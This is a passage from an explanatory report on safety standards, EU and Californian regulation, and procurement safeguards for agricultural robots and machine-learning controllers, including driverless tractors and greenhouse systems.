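Two national protocols turn the principles into tests. In *Unmanned Ground Vehicles in Agriculture*, Piovaccari, Franceschetti and colleagues (2025) compare the Japanese protocol from NARO with a French one called ARPA. The NARO protocol places standard obstacles in front of and behind the tractor. The tractor has to warn people and stop without contact. The obstacle represents a seated person, and there is no separate test for people. ARPA uses a heated child dummy, standing or lying in the field or between orchard rows. It also tests obstacle detection in a chamber with artificial fog and rain, and checks whether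 the robot stays inside an irregular field with sharp corners.

These are good tests of detection and stopping, and a farmer can understand the results. But they cover only a few staged situations, so they give little information about rare failures. Piovaccari and colleagues found no internationally recognised certification process for farm robots.

ISO 25119 covers the parts of a farm machine's control system that people's safety depends on. A team rates each hazard by how severe the injury would be, how often people are exposed, and how easily someone could avoid harm. These ratings determine the required *agricultural performance level*, from a to e. Higher levels call for more reliable hardware, better fault detection and stricter software development. A driverless tractor tends to get a poor rating for avoiding harm because nobody is on board to brake.

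The standard suits the tractor's separate brake because engineers can write the brake's logic from a specification and check it line by line. A trained policy isn't written as lines of logic that they can trace back to a requirement.

### Guidance on machine learning in safety functions

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, addresses this gap. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing functional-safety standards are sufficient for the first, the second needs additional methods, and no known methods are sufficient for the third. The report also distinguishes between ways a system can use the technology. A learned person detector that triggers the brake is part of a safety function. A steering policy backed up by an independent brake isn't, but it still affects safety if it makes the brake activate more often. The report is guidance and contains no requirements. ISO and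 IEC have been developing a technical specification, TS 22440, to follow it.

ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles. It extends the industry's existing safety standards to cover training data, testing and monitoring of AI components, and calls for a documented safety argument. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case. It gives long lists of topics that the case must address and calls for independent assessment, but doesn't prescribe a technology or a number of test hours.

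These documents cover AI or autonomous systems in general, not reinforcement learning in particular, so a team shouldn't assume that following one of them includes a review of the reward. It is safer to add the review to the safety case as a separate item, with a named person responsible for it.

### European law

As of October 2026, most new farm robots in the European Union still fall under the Machinery Directive of 2006. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) will replace it on 20 January 2027, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly.

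| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk duties for uses listed in the Act, such as some in employment and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
| By 2 August 2028 | Matching AI requirements inside the Machinery Regulation |

The Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment for six categories of product. The European Parliament's list includes two categories for machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensures a safety function: safety components that use it and machines that use it. The strawberry robot might fall into one of these two categories if a learned detector controls when its ultraviolet lamps turn off.

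The Regulation's list of definitions doesn't include self-evolving behaviour. The term clearly covers a detector that keeps learning in the field, but it is less clear whether it covers one that a manufacturer trains once and then freezes. Manufacturers may have to settle this with an assessment body case by case. Industry groups asked in a *Joint industry position* for a delay of at least 24 months to the assessment rules for AI, but the amendments of July 2026 didn't include one.

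The Machinery Regulation excludes most tractors because an older law, Regulation 167/2013, covers them, but it does apply to machinery mounted on them. Piovaccari and colleagues note that the tractor law doesn't address autonomous vehicles. A slow robot in a polytunnel may therefore need outside assessment of its learned safety functions, while there is no equivalent rule for a driverless tractor weighing several tonnes.

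The July amendments, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also stopped most of the AI Act's high-risk duties from applying directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, on matters such as risk management, quality management and incident reporting. Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that, in principle, a manufacturer won't need a second assessment under the AI Act. Tractors were already under a similar arrangement, in which the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new tractor rules on AI safety components.

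Retraining a controller doesn't always trigger new legal duties. Under the Machinery Regulation, a change is a *substantial modification* only if the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain new protective measures. A planned update that changes how a robot behaves near people may not qualify, but the team should still repeat its audit.

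### Rules in the United States

Federal farm-safety rules didn't specifically address driverless equipment as of April 2022, according to the *Board Staff Evaluation* (2022) from California's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board. The rules do require guards on moving parts and safety training.

California is much stricter. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Operation of Agricultural Equipment* requires an operator at the controls of self-propelled equipment in motion. The operator may stand beside a machine that follows a furrow, but only if the machine travels at no more than 2 miles per hour and the operator stays within 10 feet of the controls with a good view of nearby workers. This rule was still in the state's online text in September 2026.

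The rule dates from the 1970s. Driverless machines killed people before learned controllers existed. *Driverless Tractors* reports five accidents between September 1996 and October 1997, with three deaths and two severe limb injuries.

Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace-safety agency, has allowed some exceptions. In August 2021, it let two employers operate a driver-optional tractor under set conditions for up to five years. That permission has expired unless the agency extended it. Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback* reports that in 2022 the state rejected a petition from the manufacturer Monarch Tractor to remove the operator requirement. A later memo allowed driverless machines only where no workers are in the danger zone. Under that memo, a fleet like U.S. Sugar's could work in empty Californian fields but not beside a harvest crew.

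In the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Proposed Petition Decision*, staff recommended that a committee discuss warnings to workers, backup emergency stops, benchmarks for detecting people, and rules for restarting. The committee met in May 2025. Western Livestock Journal's *Farm groups seek new autonomous tractor regulation* reports that labour advocates fear for workers near autonomous tractors, while technology companies argue that automation can make farms safer. A detection benchmark would help to settle this disagreement, because both sides could argue about a measured miss rate.

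### Can a learned component carry a safety function?

Some engineers would never let people's safety depend on a learned component without conventional protection behind it, mainly because it is hard to get enough evidence that the component is safe. For a serious hazard, a common target in machinery safety is less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing that by testing takes about 3 million hours without a failure, or 68 years for U.S. Sugar's five tractors running continuously. Formal proofs don't supply the missing evidence, because current tools can't prove that a neural network recognises people in camera images.

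Nobody tests conventional software for 3 million hours either. Assessors accept it because engineers can trace each part of the program to a requirement and review it. A reviewer can tell from a braking rule what it will do at every speed, but can't tell the same about a network from its training plan. This weakens the argument that a careful training process for a learned safety function deserves similar credit.

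The better argument for learned safety functions is that conventional devices sometimes can't detect the danger. With the tractor's half-second braking delay, a padded bumper that compresses by 30 centimetres would stop it in time only at speeds below about 1.7 km/h. A simple laser scanner works at higher speeds, but it can't tell a person from tall weeds, so the tractor would stop constantly. In standing maize, the practical choices are to use a learned detector, keep people out of the field, or drive very slowly.

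The answer therefore depends on what the component does. A steering policy trained on a reward doesn't need to carry a safety function, since a short, checkable program can limit its speed and apply the brakes. A person detector may have to be learned. If so, its miss rate should be measured in the conditions of use, and it should be paired with a second sensor of a different type, such as radar. Suppose each misses one person in 100. If their errors are independent, both miss the same person one time in 10,000. But if dust blinds both in 0.5% of encounters, the combined miss rate is at least 50 times as high. Gates and fences also provide conventional protection that doesn't depend on either sensor.

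European law doesn't settle the dispute. By requiring outside assessment of some learned safety functions, it accepts that they can exist.

### When no rule applies

A greenhouse or irrigation controller may fall under none of these rules. The amended AI Act does not treat performance optimisation or automation alone as a safety function. Its definition of a safety component does include parts whose failure endangers property, which could cover a controller whose failure lets a crop freeze. But AI in a product is subject to the high-risk duties only if the product falls under listed product laws and needs outside assessment, and an ordinary climate computer doesn't meet both conditions. Workplace-safety law still covers the risk to people from the CO2 supply.

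That leaves the contract. Before paying, a buyer can ask for:

- **The reward.** This means the formula with every weight, and a list of known outcomes that it leaves out. If the supplier treats the formula as a secret, the buyer can send ten invented nights, some good and some bad, and ask for their scores. A cold crop beside a warm sensor should be one of them.
- **The audit report for the installed version.** The buyer should also get notice of every update, the right to refuse it and a way to return to the previous version.
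- **A trial against the existing rules.** It should run in the buyer's own greenhouse or orchard, with instruments that the supplier doesn't control.
- **A demonstration of the fallback.** On a cold evening, the buyer disconnects the learned controller and watches whether the heating stays on.
- **The complete logs.** Daily averages aren't enough.
- **A definition of failure.** The contract should say who pays for a lost crop and which measurement decides. If it names the sensor beside the heating pipe, the grower could lose the crop and the claim as well.
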